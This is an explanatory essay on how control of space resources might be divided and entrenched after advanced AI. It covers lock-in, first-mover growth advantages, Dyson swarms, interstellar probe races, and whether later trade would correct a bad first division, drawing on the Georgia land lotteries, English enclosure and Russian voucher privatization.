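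Whole civilisations may follow a similar pattern. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg says they seem to have a half-life, meaning that their risk of collapse doesn't rise with age. He infers that they mostly fall through bad luck rather than growing decadence. This suggests that an old civilisation isn't doomed to decay, but even a small constant risk makes collapse almost certain over millions of years. Sandberg suggests keeping backup civilisations that could resettle the space around one that failed. That would protect civilisation but not necessarily the original owner's claim, since the new settlers might keep the space for themselves.

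To last for millions of years, a ruler or owner would have to keep reducing the risk of losing their position. They might do this through what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, in which 10 secure years lead to 20 more, and then to another 40. Finnveden and colleagues add that a ruler on this path wouldn't need to start with all the technology, or even with a settled view about which values to protect.

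Seventeen such terms, each twice as long as the last, add up to about 1.3 million years, and 27 add up to about 1.3 billion. If every term lasted ten years, reaching a million years would take 100,000 successes in a row.

| Chance of surviving each term | A million years in ten-year terms | A million years in doubling terms | A billion years in doubling terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | Practically zero | 17% | 6% |
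| 99% | Practically zero | 84% | 76% |
| 99.9% | Practically zero | 98% | 97% |

These figures assume that every term is as safe as the first, although the 17th lasts about 655,000 years. For that to be true, the ruler must roughly halve the yearly risk with each new term. That might be possible while there are obvious dangers to remove, such as disloyal generals, old age and reliance on a single vulnerable planet. It would be much harder once the only dangers left were ones nobody had thought of.

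If MacAskill is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. He suggests that the American founders might turn out to have passed it. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years, and could last much longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI then enforces institutions based on those values. By the same reasoning, a company that secured its claims in space for ten years could use that time to secure them for twenty.

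### Whether early choices wash out

MacAskill argues that the upheavals of the past needn't continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. He is replying to the many people who expect the effects of present choices to wash out as later events swamp them. On their view, it hardly matters who gets the galaxies first, because a million years of wars, revolutions and conversions will leave no trace of the original division. The roulette comparison shows only that change can stop. Whether it will stop for human societies depends on immortality, alignment and the other mechanisms he describes.

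People who believe in washing out often make an exception for extinction. MacAskill argues that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of space. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who uses the galaxies, rather than whether anybody does. Someone who still thinks preventing extinction matters for the far future therefore accepts that early events can decide who holds the galaxies, and that this makes a predictable difference.

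Distant colonies might drift apart and abandon their founder's wishes. Finnveden and colleagues think each expedition could carry the same goals and the same methods for preserving them, along with an agreed procedure for settling differences if two colonies later met. They contrast this with Hanson's view of space colonisation, which involves far more variation and selection. Sandberg points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that one end of an intergalactic civilisation might make a deal with aliens that the other end wouldn't hear about for a billion years. The two ends could therefore make conflicting promises even if both kept their founder's values perfectly.

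Selection could also favour careless colonies. Constant testing and resetting takes time, so colonies that skipped it might reach new stars first. If they spread 1% faster, they would reach a galaxy a million light-years away about 10,000 years before the others, with plenty of time to fortify it. But this worry applies mainly to settlers who move from star to star. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes fly directly from the solar system to each galaxy, so few generations of colonies could drift or compete along the way.

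A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would fight until natural selection took over again. They might, if they could gain more from conquest than they lost by fighting. But if territory is easy to defend, less efficient institutions would survive anyway, and selection would have much less effect once every star had an owner.

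Early differences between owners could also disappear peacefully. Finnveden and colleagues allow that institutions that keep doing philosophy might come to behave similarly, for example if there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually find. The original owners could then keep their galaxies forever and still use them much as anyone else would have. An institution that had banned philosophy to protect its goals would be the exception, so the least reflective owners would have the most lasting influence on how their galaxies were used.

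MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future could only be excellent or worthless, with a 50% chance of each, removing a third of the variance would be like learning that one of them had a 79% chance. The estimate is his personal judgment, not a model's output, and it covers everything from dictatorship to self-modification without a separate figure for the division of space. Even if he is right, about two-thirds of the variance would remain after 2100.

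## When a head start in space becomes decisive

If stars and galaxies are easy to hold, whoever takes them first will probably keep them. Postponing claims is then safe only if nobody can gain a decisive strategic advantage during the wait. A leader could gain one without owning everything, and how long a lead it would need depends mostly on how fast it is growing.

Jordan Stone, who would ban interstellar travel until people know how to prevent disasters that spread between stars, divides the contest into three stages. First, somebody might dominate Earth, probably by controlling the most powerful AI or machines that copy themselves. If nobody does, somebody might capture most of the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm. If nobody does that either, the contest moves to other stars. Stone guesses that events on Earth will settle about 70% of the long-term future and events around the Sun about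 30%, leaving almost nothing for the stars. Stone admits that giving the stars so little weight may be a minority view.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose two rivals each start with one robot factory, their factories double in number every d years, and one rival starts L years before the other. After t years, the leader has 2^(t/d) factories and the follower has 2^((t − L)/d). The leader therefore has 2^(L/d) times as many factories for as long as both keep doubling. A one-year lead gives it twice as many if factories double every year, and 2¹², or 4,096, times as many if they double every month. In the monthly case, the follower would have to start with 4,096 factories to match the leader immediately.

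The gap closes if each rival has its own territory and both territories have the same limits. The leader stops growing when it fills its territory, and the follower, which started L years later, fills its own exactly L years after that. Once the leader stopped growing, even a 4,096-fold gap would halve every month and disappear in 12 months, so the leader would have to use its advantage before that year ended.

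But if both rivals take from the same unowned stock, the leader uses up what the follower would have needed. When the stock runs out, the leader has 2^(L/d) times as much as the follower, and their shares stay that way.

| Doubling time | Leader's size relative to the follower, with a one-year lead | Leader's share when a common stock runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |
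| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |
| 6 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 53% |

Under first possession, then, the same one-year lead could be worth almost everything or hardly more than half.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

These calculations assume that the doubling time stays constant. Tom Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) that growth might keep accelerating after AGI, because countries could turn output into more workers by building robots and chips. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. He uses the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output and k is a constant. Output first doubles after 1 / (2kY₀) years, so a country that starts twice as big doubles in half the time.

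For example, suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and everyone else has 40%. The two sides neither trade nor copy each other, and the larger bloc takes ten years to double its output for the first time.

| Years | Output of the larger bloc | Output of everyone else | Larger bloc's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |
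| 19.9 | 12,000 | 119 | 99% |

The formula gives infinite output in year 20, so growth would have to slow before then. But by that time the larger bloc could have outgrown everyone else without attacking anybody.

A country with less than half of world output couldn't do this alone, because the others could trade with one another and grow as a larger bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, but together with its allies it already produces more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson says a similar rise would take America to about 70%. (If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose from 1:3 to 8:3, America would have 73%.)

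No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt the leader too. Davidson imagines output everywhere falling to a third of its previous level for a while. A leader whose economy was about to start doubling every few months might accept that loss, or threaten to cut off trade to get a deal that kept it ahead.

Davidson finds copying a much more serious obstacle. American AI companies would make the most money by selling advice to factories that already exist, and most of those are abroad. If an American AI taught a German company to build robots that build robots, the robots would be in Germany. The American government could forbid such sales, but its own companies would oppose the ban. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks the most likely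 version is that the United States and its allies extend their limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to stop once AI systems do all the sensitive research, because no human would know enough to leak. They think even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a lead of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

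Members of a winning bloc might hold back for fear of one another. If 51 of 100 equal owners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, or promises that AI systems enforce, could overcome this fear. A single country faces less of this risk, since its government can stop regions from breaking away.

A company would have a harder time. In Forethought's example, a company has bought $1 trillion of factories and machines and has a monopoly on the best AI, which it expects to lose within months or years. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's machines doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI they would take about a year to double, so the company would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible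 than he did then, because better software might improve AI a great deal before the factories started multiplying.

Davidson argues that a country far ahead on Earth could keep its lead by taking the solar system's resources first. Otherwise, it would lose that lead once everyone reached the limits of technology. If it had 90% of world output and took 90% of the solar system's resources, the others could copy all its inventions and still never get more than the remaining 10%. A country with 60% of output might be able to take only 60%, unless early claims in space make later ones easier, which Davidson leaves as an open question.

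He also told Stone that Earth probably has so much room for growth that someone would win there before going to space. The amount of energy available supports his claim. The sunlight reaching Earth is almost 15,000 times the 12 trillion watts that humanity controls, which leaves room for nearly 14 doublings, and the larger bloc in the table above needed fewer than eight to reach 99%. People couldn't use all that sunlight without ruining the planet, but better technology could raise output without using more energy.

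Stone replies that a weaker country might overtake the leader by moving its effort into space. The weaker country might already have mines and factories there, or be willing to spend an enormous amount while its rivals were struggling to survive. This is possible, but the leader would probably have similar machines and strong reason to use them. Stone adds that if he controlled a Dyson swarm with human-level AI, he would still fear a superintelligence on Earth, but not Earth's economy.

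### Keeping rivals on the ground

The first country to settle space might try to stop others from following. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse assesses whether that country could do this by filling low orbits with debris.

A rocket leaving Earth spends about 500 seconds in the most crowded region. Moorhouse calculates the expected number of fatal collisions, C, by multiplying the density of dangerous debris by the rocket's cross-section, its speed relative to the debris and the time it spends there. The rocket's chance of getting through is e^(−C). At present C is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one loss in two million launches. Satellites face far more danger because they stay in orbit for years.

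Moorhouse thinks an accidental chain reaction of collisions in orbit wouldn't trap anyone on Earth. Even if it made launches 500,000 times as dangerous, about 78% of rockets would get through, and each successful launch would cost about 28% more.

Debris released deliberately could be worse. By Moorhouse's formula, if about 6,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized particles were in orbit, only 37% of rockets would get through. With 41,000 tonnes, fewer than one in a thousand would. For comparison, nearly 15,000 tons of human-made objects are in orbit now. But the formula assumes that every particle is the most damaging size and that every hit is fatal. Moorhouse expects shielding to make such a blockade very difficult. Small particles also fall out of orbit quickly, so the leader would have to keep replacing them, and other countries could see it doing so.

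Shooting rockets down might work better. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* points out that armed forces very likely already study how to stop nuclear missiles soon after launch. A country that could do that reliably could probably stop spacecraft as well. It would then have the solar system to itself even if its industry grew slowly.

### Around the Sun

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury shows how fast a Dyson swarm might grow. The swarm starts with one square kilometre of solar panels and has to reach about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, which takes about 55 doublings. Mining ends after 31 years, and processing and placing the last batch takes another five. The whole swarm takes about 36 years to complete, an average of eight months per doubling.

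The swarm grows much faster than one doubling every five years, because the existing collectors keep powering the mines while new ones are in production. Stone describes the five years that each batch takes as essentially the doubling time, but at that rate the swarm would take 275 years. A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance receives about 9 kilowatts of sunlight and delivers 3, of which 0.3 goes into lifting material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 million joules, so 0.3 kilowatts lifts about a tonne a year. Half of that is usable, and a new square metre needs 3.9 kilograms, so each square metre supplies enough material for about 130 more every year.

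Stone has reworked the plan to use asteroids, include the cost of refining, and put the collectors closer to the Sun. In one of his examples, the collectors' area grows 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five, which implies average doubling times of 7.6 and 8.3 months. If one company starts with $500 million and a rival notices four years later, the rival would need $40 billion to catch up.

Stone also gives an example in which the leader has about five times as much energy as the follower. At 7.6 months per doubling, that is a lead of about a year and a half. That advantage might not be enough to conquer a rival that could defend itself with few resources. Stone also imagines an asteroid-mining company with a five-year lead, which would make it about 150 times as big as its follower.

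His estimate that a whole swarm would take 20 to 60 years is subjective, and he hasn't published the model behind it. Stone suspects that after AGI, making a collector could take days or weeks, although a shortage of some rare material might slow everything down. If the swarm doubled every month, 55 doublings would take less than five years, and even a three-month lead would make the leader's swarm eight times as big as its rival's.

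A swarm would matter long before it was complete. One thousandth of the Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10²³ watts, which is 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth and about 32 billion times the power humanity controls. (Stone says 700 million times Earth's energy, which matches neither figure.) Collectors lose some of this energy when they convert it, but the advantage over Earth would still be overwhelming. In the Mercury plan, the swarm intercepts a thousandth of the Sun's light ten doublings before completion, with more than six years of work left.

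Stone thinks a builder might manage to disguise what it was doing for a while, but he gives this only about a 20% chance.

Latecomers could probably still find building materials, since Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a complete swarm of solar collectors needs less than 0.1% of the mass of the planets. Sunlight is the scarce resource, because a collector close to the Sun shades everything behind it. Stone expects rivals to build closer and closer in, until their collectors melt or can't get rid of heat cheaply enough. He thinks this suggests that one owner might end up with the whole Sun. But that owner could be a latecomer whose collectors tolerate more heat, so a head start would be decisive only if the first builder could also stop others from building inside its orbit.

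### Among the stars

Suppose one group sets off for Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, while another stays and builds a swarm around the Sun. Stone thinks the group that stays is more likely to win the galaxy. Without a swarm to power the launch, it would be very hard to get a spacecraft to Alpha Centauri in much less than 100 years. If the spacecraft relied on lasers near the Sun to speed up or slow down, the swarm's owner could block them.

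Once two groups can launch at nearly the speed of light, a short head start matters only for nearby stars. Suppose the leader sends a probe at 99% of the speed of light and a follower launches one a year later. Over 99 light-years, light gains one year on the leader's probe, so the follower can't be the first to reach any star closer than that. At 1,000 light-years, the follower can make up the year by using about 6% more energy per kilogram than the leader. For the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, it needs only 0.002% more.

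The follower may not need much of the Sun either. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a whole swarm would need 2.3 hours to launch 30-gram replicators at 99% of the speed of light to every reachable galaxy. A follower with one part in 4,097 of the swarm would need about 13 months, or 18 million years if the replicators had to weigh 500 tons. With light replicators, a follower could therefore compete for distant galaxies using a tiny share of the sunlight, and controlling the Sun would decide who gets them mainly because the owner could stop others from launching.

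Armstrong and Sandberg give several reasons why a group might launch early even if it had no use for the galaxies. It might want to stop criminals or dissidents from escaping, and the surest way would be to have "police probes" waiting wherever they could go. It might also fear that someone else would take the galaxies and use them against it. Each group could see its own launch as a precaution and any other group's as an attack, so every group would have a reason to launch first.

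All of this assumes that probes can survive the trip. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that hitting a dust particle of about a billionth of a gram would destroy an unshielded probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light. They estimate that about one probe in 31 would reach the most distant galaxies, so their design sends 40 to each. The number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would require 31¹⁰, or nearly 10¹⁵, probes per galaxy. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest assumptions in their design, and say that ten times as much large dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group. The contest would then be mostly for nearer targets, and a head start would matter more.

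### Burning the cosmic commons

A race to settle the stars could also change what kind of people own them. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines settlers who land at a star, build industry and launch "seeds" towards further stars. Nobody enforces property rights over empty stars, so whoever arrives first gets them. Settlers differ in what they want, each colony acts for itself, and the process lasts a very long time.

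Suppose each colony at the frontier sends out a million seeds, of which 100 survive to found new colonies. Some settlers could spread faster by leaving each star sooner with fewer seeds, or by flying faster and losing more on the way. If ten seeds per colony still survived, their numbers would keep growing and they would move ahead of everyone else. Other groups could overtake them in turn by accepting even heavier losses, until an average of only one seed per colony survived. A group that went any faster would die out. Settlers who wanted to stay and enjoy their star would still exist, but they would find the stars ahead of them already taken.

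At that point, almost all the resources a frontier colony puts into seeds are lost. Tougher seeds also become extremely valuable. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the journey, one in a million would survive with twice the penetrating distance, and one in a thousand with four times. Hanson expects settlers behind the frontier to hurry after it, taking what they can use quickly and leaving anything slow to extract. Much of the matter in settled space would therefore go unused, and the rest would go into launching more seeds.

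In the same model, Hanson finds two cases in which colonists do best to stay in the solar system until growth there slows down, because staying a little longer lets them launch many more seeds. This fits Stone's view that people will compete for the Sun before they compete for other stars.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this kind of selection needs many short hops, whereas their direct flights would leave no more than two or three generations between any colony and home. *Space races* accepts the contrast but adds that their plan isn't optimised for speed, and that competition might lead launchers to choose different strategies.

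Rivals could then waste energy on ever faster probes from the first launch onward, because the follower can overtake the leader's probe to a distant galaxy by using slightly more energy, and the leader can respond in the same way.

Property rights would slow the race, but someone would have to enforce them. Hanson (1998), in an email to Wei Dai, says the effort needed to catch settlers who slip ahead of the agreed frontier grows roughly exponentially with how far ahead they are. Dai suggests that other settlers in the same area would have to catch them. He also thinks the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors mostly untouched. Hanson doubts the interiors would stay untouched for long, but says someone would need to model this to be sure.

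Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era. If they don't coordinate, competition will shape the settlers' habits, much as it shapes those of animals and plants. The best time to coordinate would be before the first launches, while inspectors can still reach every launcher.

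## Whether later trade would correct a bad first division

If nobody coordinates before the first launches, a few fast settlers might end up with most of the stars. But someone who got a galaxy through luck or haste may care about it much less than somebody else does, and could sell it to them. If such deals are easy, a bad first division might do little lasting harm.

The economist Ronald Coase made the best-known version of this argument in 1960. Suppose legal ownership is clear, and it costs nothing to find a trading partner, bargain and enforce the deal. People will keep trading until no remaining deal would benefit both sides. Each resource will end up with whoever is willing to pay most for it, no matter who owned it first.

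Other economists named this the Coase theorem. Medema (2014), in *The World(s) in the Model(s)*, finds several signs that Coase didn't think he was proposing an important new idea. Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, point out that Coase also argued that bargaining costs can delay or prevent the good outcome. They add two other obstacles that economists have studied since. One trader may be powerful enough to distort the market, and buyers and sellers may hide how much they want something.

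### Better use doesn't mean fairer ownership

The galaxy in the earlier example is worth $10,000 to Ana and $1 million to Ben. If the law gives it to Ana, Ben buys it, perhaps for $500,000. If the law gives it to Ben, he keeps it. Ben uses the galaxy in both cases, so trade corrects any mistake about who uses it. But Ana gets $500,000 in the first case and nothing in the second.

Coase's argument supports the claim that trade will move resources to better uses, but not that it will leave wealth and power with the right people. In a sale, the seller gets something she values at least as much as what she gives up, so someone who starts with most of the universe will still be enormously rich after selling parts of it. People who start with nothing can't buy a fairer share.

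Even the first claim is weaker than it sounds, because how much people will pay depends on how much they have. A trillionaire might pay $1,000 to have a star named after him. Someone with no money might want to live near the same star but couldn't outbid him. If she had owned it first, she might have refused a million dollars for it. So even after trade, how the star is used can depend on who owned it first, and economists would call either result efficient.

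### Trade between groups with different aims

People can also trade for moral reasons. The reference entry *Moral trade* gives the example of Greg, who cares more about animals than poverty, and Paul, who cares more about poverty. Greg could give money to the poor in return for Paul becoming a vegetarian, and both would think the world had improved.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply this idea to the galaxies. They suppose that most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar society that would fit inside the Milky Way. A smaller group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind where it is. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second everything else, and both would get nearly the best future they could imagine.

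Suppose the first group starts with 99% of every galaxy and the utilitarians with 1%. If 20 billion galaxies are reachable, the utilitarians' share is equivalent to 200 million galaxies. Under the deal, they trade their 1% of the Milky Way for the first group's 99% of every other galaxy, so their holdings grow almost a hundredfold. The first group gives up galaxies it had little use for and gets the last 1% of the Milky Way, the one it cares about.

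The utilitarians still couldn't get the Milky Way, or much say over how people live there. If the majority treated digital minds badly out of indifference, the utilitarians could probably pay the majority to stop, but they couldn't afford to change something the majority cared about deeply. The majority might also vote to ban the kinds of minds the utilitarians wanted to create, even in distant galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that majority rule could block valuable futures in this way.

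This trade works because the first group soon has enough. Groups gain much less from trade when both want as many galaxies as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who both value worship but believe in different gods. Neither can offer the other anything better than more galaxies, so each does about as well by keeping what they have.

Sometimes two such groups can share the same resources. If one wants blissful minds and the other wants wise ones, they could create minds that are both. Suppose these mixed societies are 90% as good, for each group, as the best use of the same resources. If the second group starts with 1% of the galaxies and makes that share mixed, the first group gains the equivalent of 0.9% of the galaxies. In return, the first group could make up to 9% of the galaxies mixed, giving up a tenth of their value, without losing more than it gained.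 The second group would then have mixed societies in 10% of the galaxies, which would be 9% as good for it as having all the galaxies put to its preferred use.

The table shows the most that the second group could get by trading, as a percentage of what it would get if it controlled everything. It assumes that bargaining costs nothing and that the second group gets all the gains from trade.

| What the two groups want | Second group starts with 1% | Second group starts with 50% |
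| --- | --- | --- |
| The first wants the Milky Way, the second wants as many galaxies as possible | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| One wants bliss and the other wisdom, and mixed societies are 90% as good for each | 9% | 94% |
| They want to worship different gods | 1% | 50% |

The first division therefore matters a great deal unless most owners are easily satisfied, in which case it hardly matters. Few people today want as many galaxies as possible. But Forethought suggests that such aims might become much more common, either because AI helps people think through their values or because very rich people have already satisfied their other wishes. As a rough guess, altruists' share of the people with these unlimited aims would be about ten times their share of the population. If one person in 1,000 were altruistic, altruists would make up about 1% of the people with such aims.

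The timing of a bargain also matters, because an early deal could achieve a lot that a later one couldn't. Someone who is not yet rich might give up any claim to distant galaxies in return for a long, comfortable life. Once they have that life, extra galaxies may be the only thing left for them to want, which would make them much harder to satisfy.

Some reasons for trade should last even after people have invented nearly everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention owners who prefer rocky planets, beautiful regions or places near the Sun. Others might want goods sooner, or be more willing to risk claiming a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. But people also trade today because they disagree about what will happen, as when one investor expects a share price to rise and another expects a fall. Superintelligent advisers might remove many of these disagreements.

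### Threats

A bargainer can offer to do something good for the other side, or threaten to do something bad. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to create and mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. If he gives in, he loses the galaxies. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat so that others will believe her next time. Either way, Bob ends up worse off than if Alice had never existed, which isn't true of an ordinary trade.

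Threats could undo the benefits of trade even if carrying them out took only a small share of resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats. If everyone uses the other 99% well and harms count as much as benefits, the total value is 99 − 1, or 98% of the maximum. If harms count 100 times as much, the total is 99 − 100, or −1%, which is worse than an empty universe.

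Threats could also make the division of resources worse, because they reward people who are willing to be cruel. The owner of one galaxy could threaten to fill it with suffering, and the owner of a million galaxies might give up many of them to prevent this. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people with the best values would be least willing to make threats. These people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

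Laws against extortion would help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that lawmakers could easily ban every harmful threat. Courts today punish threats of violence but let people ask for money by saying they will be sad without it. Exactly where the law should draw the line between these cases is unclear, and people who expected to profit from threats might not agree to a strict rule. A code that banned suffering on a vast scale, such as the one that Forethought's nightwatchmen would enforce, might prevent the worst threats without defining every kind of threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked deeply into the subject, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

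### Land lotteries in Georgia

In the first third of the nineteenth century, the American state of Georgia gave away almost three-quarters of its land to white settlers in eight lotteries. The authorities had taken this land from Native Americans, mainly the Creeks and the Cherokees, and driven them out. Land companies had bribed Georgia's politicians in the 1790s, so the state wanted a method that nobody could rig. Officials drew names from one barrel and parcels of land from another. Winners could sell at once without visiting their land.

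Before each lottery, surveyors who often knew little about the land divided each area into equal parcels. Parcel size varied between areas, from 40 to 490 acres. One area had 490-acre parcels because its eastern part was a swamp, although the land further west was much better. Bleakley and Ferrie used the lotteries to test whether trade corrects a bad first division. They compared later farm sizes in the lottery area with those in counties up to 200 kilometres outside it, where settlers had mostly acquired land gradually.

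As late as 1880, 50 to 80 years after the lotteries, each extra acre in the original parcels still meant roughly one extra acre in the average farm. The effect had halved by 1900, and it took about 150 years to disappear. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that the badly sized farms lowered land values by about 20% in the late nineteenth century. (They describe their paper as preliminary.)

Farms were hard to resize because a farmer usually needs adjoining land. If five neighbours would do better with one large farm, any of them can refuse to sell until the others offer a very high price. Small changes may be impossible even when everyone is reasonable. Suppose two neighbouring farms are each 10 acres too small, and a farm's loss in units is the square of its shortfall in acres, so each loses 100. If one buys 10 acres from the other, it gains 100, but the other is now 20 acres too small and loses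 400, which is 300 more than before. No price would make both farmers better off, because the seller loses more than the buyer gains.

Land changed owners much faster than farms changed size. Bleakley and Ferrie cite an estimate by the economist David Weiman, based on tax records from four counties, that only 12% of landowners had won the parcel they occupied. Weiman's *Peopling the Land by Lottery?* (1991) describes how large slaveholders bought the best cotton land early, often before they moved there, and pushed small farmers onto poorer soil. Trade took over a century to correct farm sizes, but it quickly moved the best land from a broad group of lottery winners to large slaveholders, and it returned nothing to the Creeks or the Cherokees.

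A delay of 150 years would hardly matter to someone who expected to own a galaxy for a billion years. AI agents could also have solved some of Georgia's problems. Many farmers there abandoned their land after a bad year, and neighbours who wanted to buy it couldn't find them. But AI agents might also be very good at working out how long to hold out for a higher price. Immortality could make holdouts worse, because a stubborn owner would never die and leave the land to heirs who might sell.

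Stars don't need to be next to each other the way fields do, so most owners of space resources would find trading easier than landowners do. The exception is a group that wants a whole galaxy. If governments gave everyone an equal share of every galaxy, each of eight billion people would own about 31 stars in the Milky Way. To make the deal described above, the majority would have to buy out 80 million utilitarians, any of whom could refuse. The deal would be much easier if the first division gave people whole galaxies and gave the Milky Way to a single body that could bargain over it.

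Bleakley and Ferrie think farm sizes persisted because Georgia gave every parcel an owner at the start. Alabama and Florida also used square grids, but they sold land only as buyers arrived, so a farmer who wanted more could often find unclaimed land nearby. This is evidence for leaving some resources unassigned for later rounds instead of dividing everything at once.

Laws can also block useful trades. Turtle Talk's *Randall Akee on Checkerboarding and Coase* summarises the economist Randall Akee's study of land that the federal government had divided between the Agua Caliente tribe and a non-Indian owner. For decades, legal restrictions made it hard to sell, mortgage or lease the tribe's land, and people built very little housing there. After the government relaxed the restrictions in 1959, the number of homes and the value of property rose to match those on the non-Indian land, as Coase's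 argument predicts. The case also suggests that a ban on selling shares of space could cause economic losses, even if it protected the owners. However, the similar property values don't show that the two groups of owners became equally rich.

### Enclosing English villages

English villages had a similar problem with holdouts. Before enclosure, a farmer's land often lay in narrow strips scattered across large open fields. Combining the strips into separate farms could raise output, but at first a village could do this only if everyone agreed, according to NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality*. Enclosure had begun in the Middle Ages, but after centuries of voluntary bargaining, large parts of England were still unenclosed in 1700.

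Parliament then changed the rule so that the owners of three-quarters of a parish's land, by value, could together ask for an act enclosing all of it, even if everyone else objected. A lord who owned that much himself could therefore overrule all his neighbours.

Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, measured how parliamentary enclosure affected harvests and inequality. Landowners who expected to gain most were more likely to apply, so a direct comparison of enclosed and open parishes would have been misleading. The researchers therefore looked at how often Parliament approved applications from nearby parishes that would probably have had the same local politicians on their committees. Bills often failed because they broke detailed procedural rules, so a parish's chance of enclosure depended partly on how strictly its committee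 applied them.

Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer estimate that, in parishes where this made the difference, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45% and the Gini coefficient for the value of landholdings by 22 percentage points. The average coefficient was 74. They estimate that enclosure raised yields by about 10 or 11% in an average parish, which is 75–78% less, because many parishes had already enclosed some of their land and had less to gain. Using separate records of land owned by charities, they find that enclosure raised rents by about 25% of the average rent.

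Better land use therefore coincided with greater inequality. A Cato Institute summary of the research reports an earlier finding that the number of small landowners fell by 21% in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure but didn't change in unenclosed ones. Enclosure was expensive, so people who couldn't borrow may have had to sell. Some villagers also lost customary rights without compensation, often because those rights were hard to prove.

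AI might reduce some of these losses by making surveys and legal work very cheap and by helping lenders judge whether a small owner would repay a loan. But easier trade wouldn't help people whose rights the law didn't recognise, because they would have nothing to sell. People who arrived after the first division of space, or AI systems that governments didn't count as owners, could be in the same position.

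English enclosure is only weak evidence about voluntary trade between galaxies, because Parliament let large owners force it on others. It suggests that when holdouts cause too much trouble, people may give up on voluntary trade and change the rules. Heldring and colleagues measure yields and landholdings around 1830, so their results don't show whether later sales reduced the inequality. If the owners of three-quarters of the stars could rearrange everyone's holdings, they might put the stars to better use, but small owners would have to trust them to pay fairly.

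### Russian vouchers

Russia's voucher privatization resembles an equal division of space much more closely. From late 1992 to mid-1994, the government gave nearly every citizen, about 148 million people, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange their vouchers for shares in state companies, put them into investment funds or sell them for cash. Many sold theirs for less than $10. Some of the funds collapsed or disappeared, and their investors were left with nothing.

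The vouchers were equal, but they covered only part of each company. Workers and managers could get shares in their own firms on special terms, and in most firms they chose an option that let them together buy 51%. Managers were then well placed to buy out their workers, many of whom needed money because inflation had destroyed their savings. In 1995 the government also let a few banks take large stakes in oil and metal companies, in return for loans that it never repaid.

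Within a decade of the first vouchers, a few business owners, known as oligarchs, controlled much of Russia's large industry. The equal first handout didn't prevent this concentration. Resale doesn't explain all of it, though, because the loan scheme gave some of the best companies to people with political connections.

Russians sold their vouchers during an economic collapse, when courts were weak and hardly anyone knew what the companies were worth. Owners of galaxies might be much richer and could ask an honest AI adviser whether a price was fair, so they would have less reason to sell in a panic. But someone who didn't care about distant galaxies might still sell them cheaply after excellent advice. Under Coase's argument, that sale would be a success, even though it would leave the buyer with more power.

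Immortality would make such concentration harder to reverse. On Earth, large fortunes often break up when the owner dies, because heirs divide the money and governments tax it. An owner who never died could keep everything, and would have millions of years to buy more. Russia's largest private oil company, Yukos, lost its main assets after 2003 because the government took them through tax claims and the courts, not because ordinary Russians bought them back.

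### Trading before and after launch

Forethought expects superintelligence to make bargaining much easier. People could have huge numbers of AI delegates looking for deals that benefit everyone, using very few resources compared with the gains. AI could also make contracts that nobody can break, so traders wouldn't have to trust each other. This would remove many of the problems that slowed trade in Georgia and England, at least while the traders were close together.

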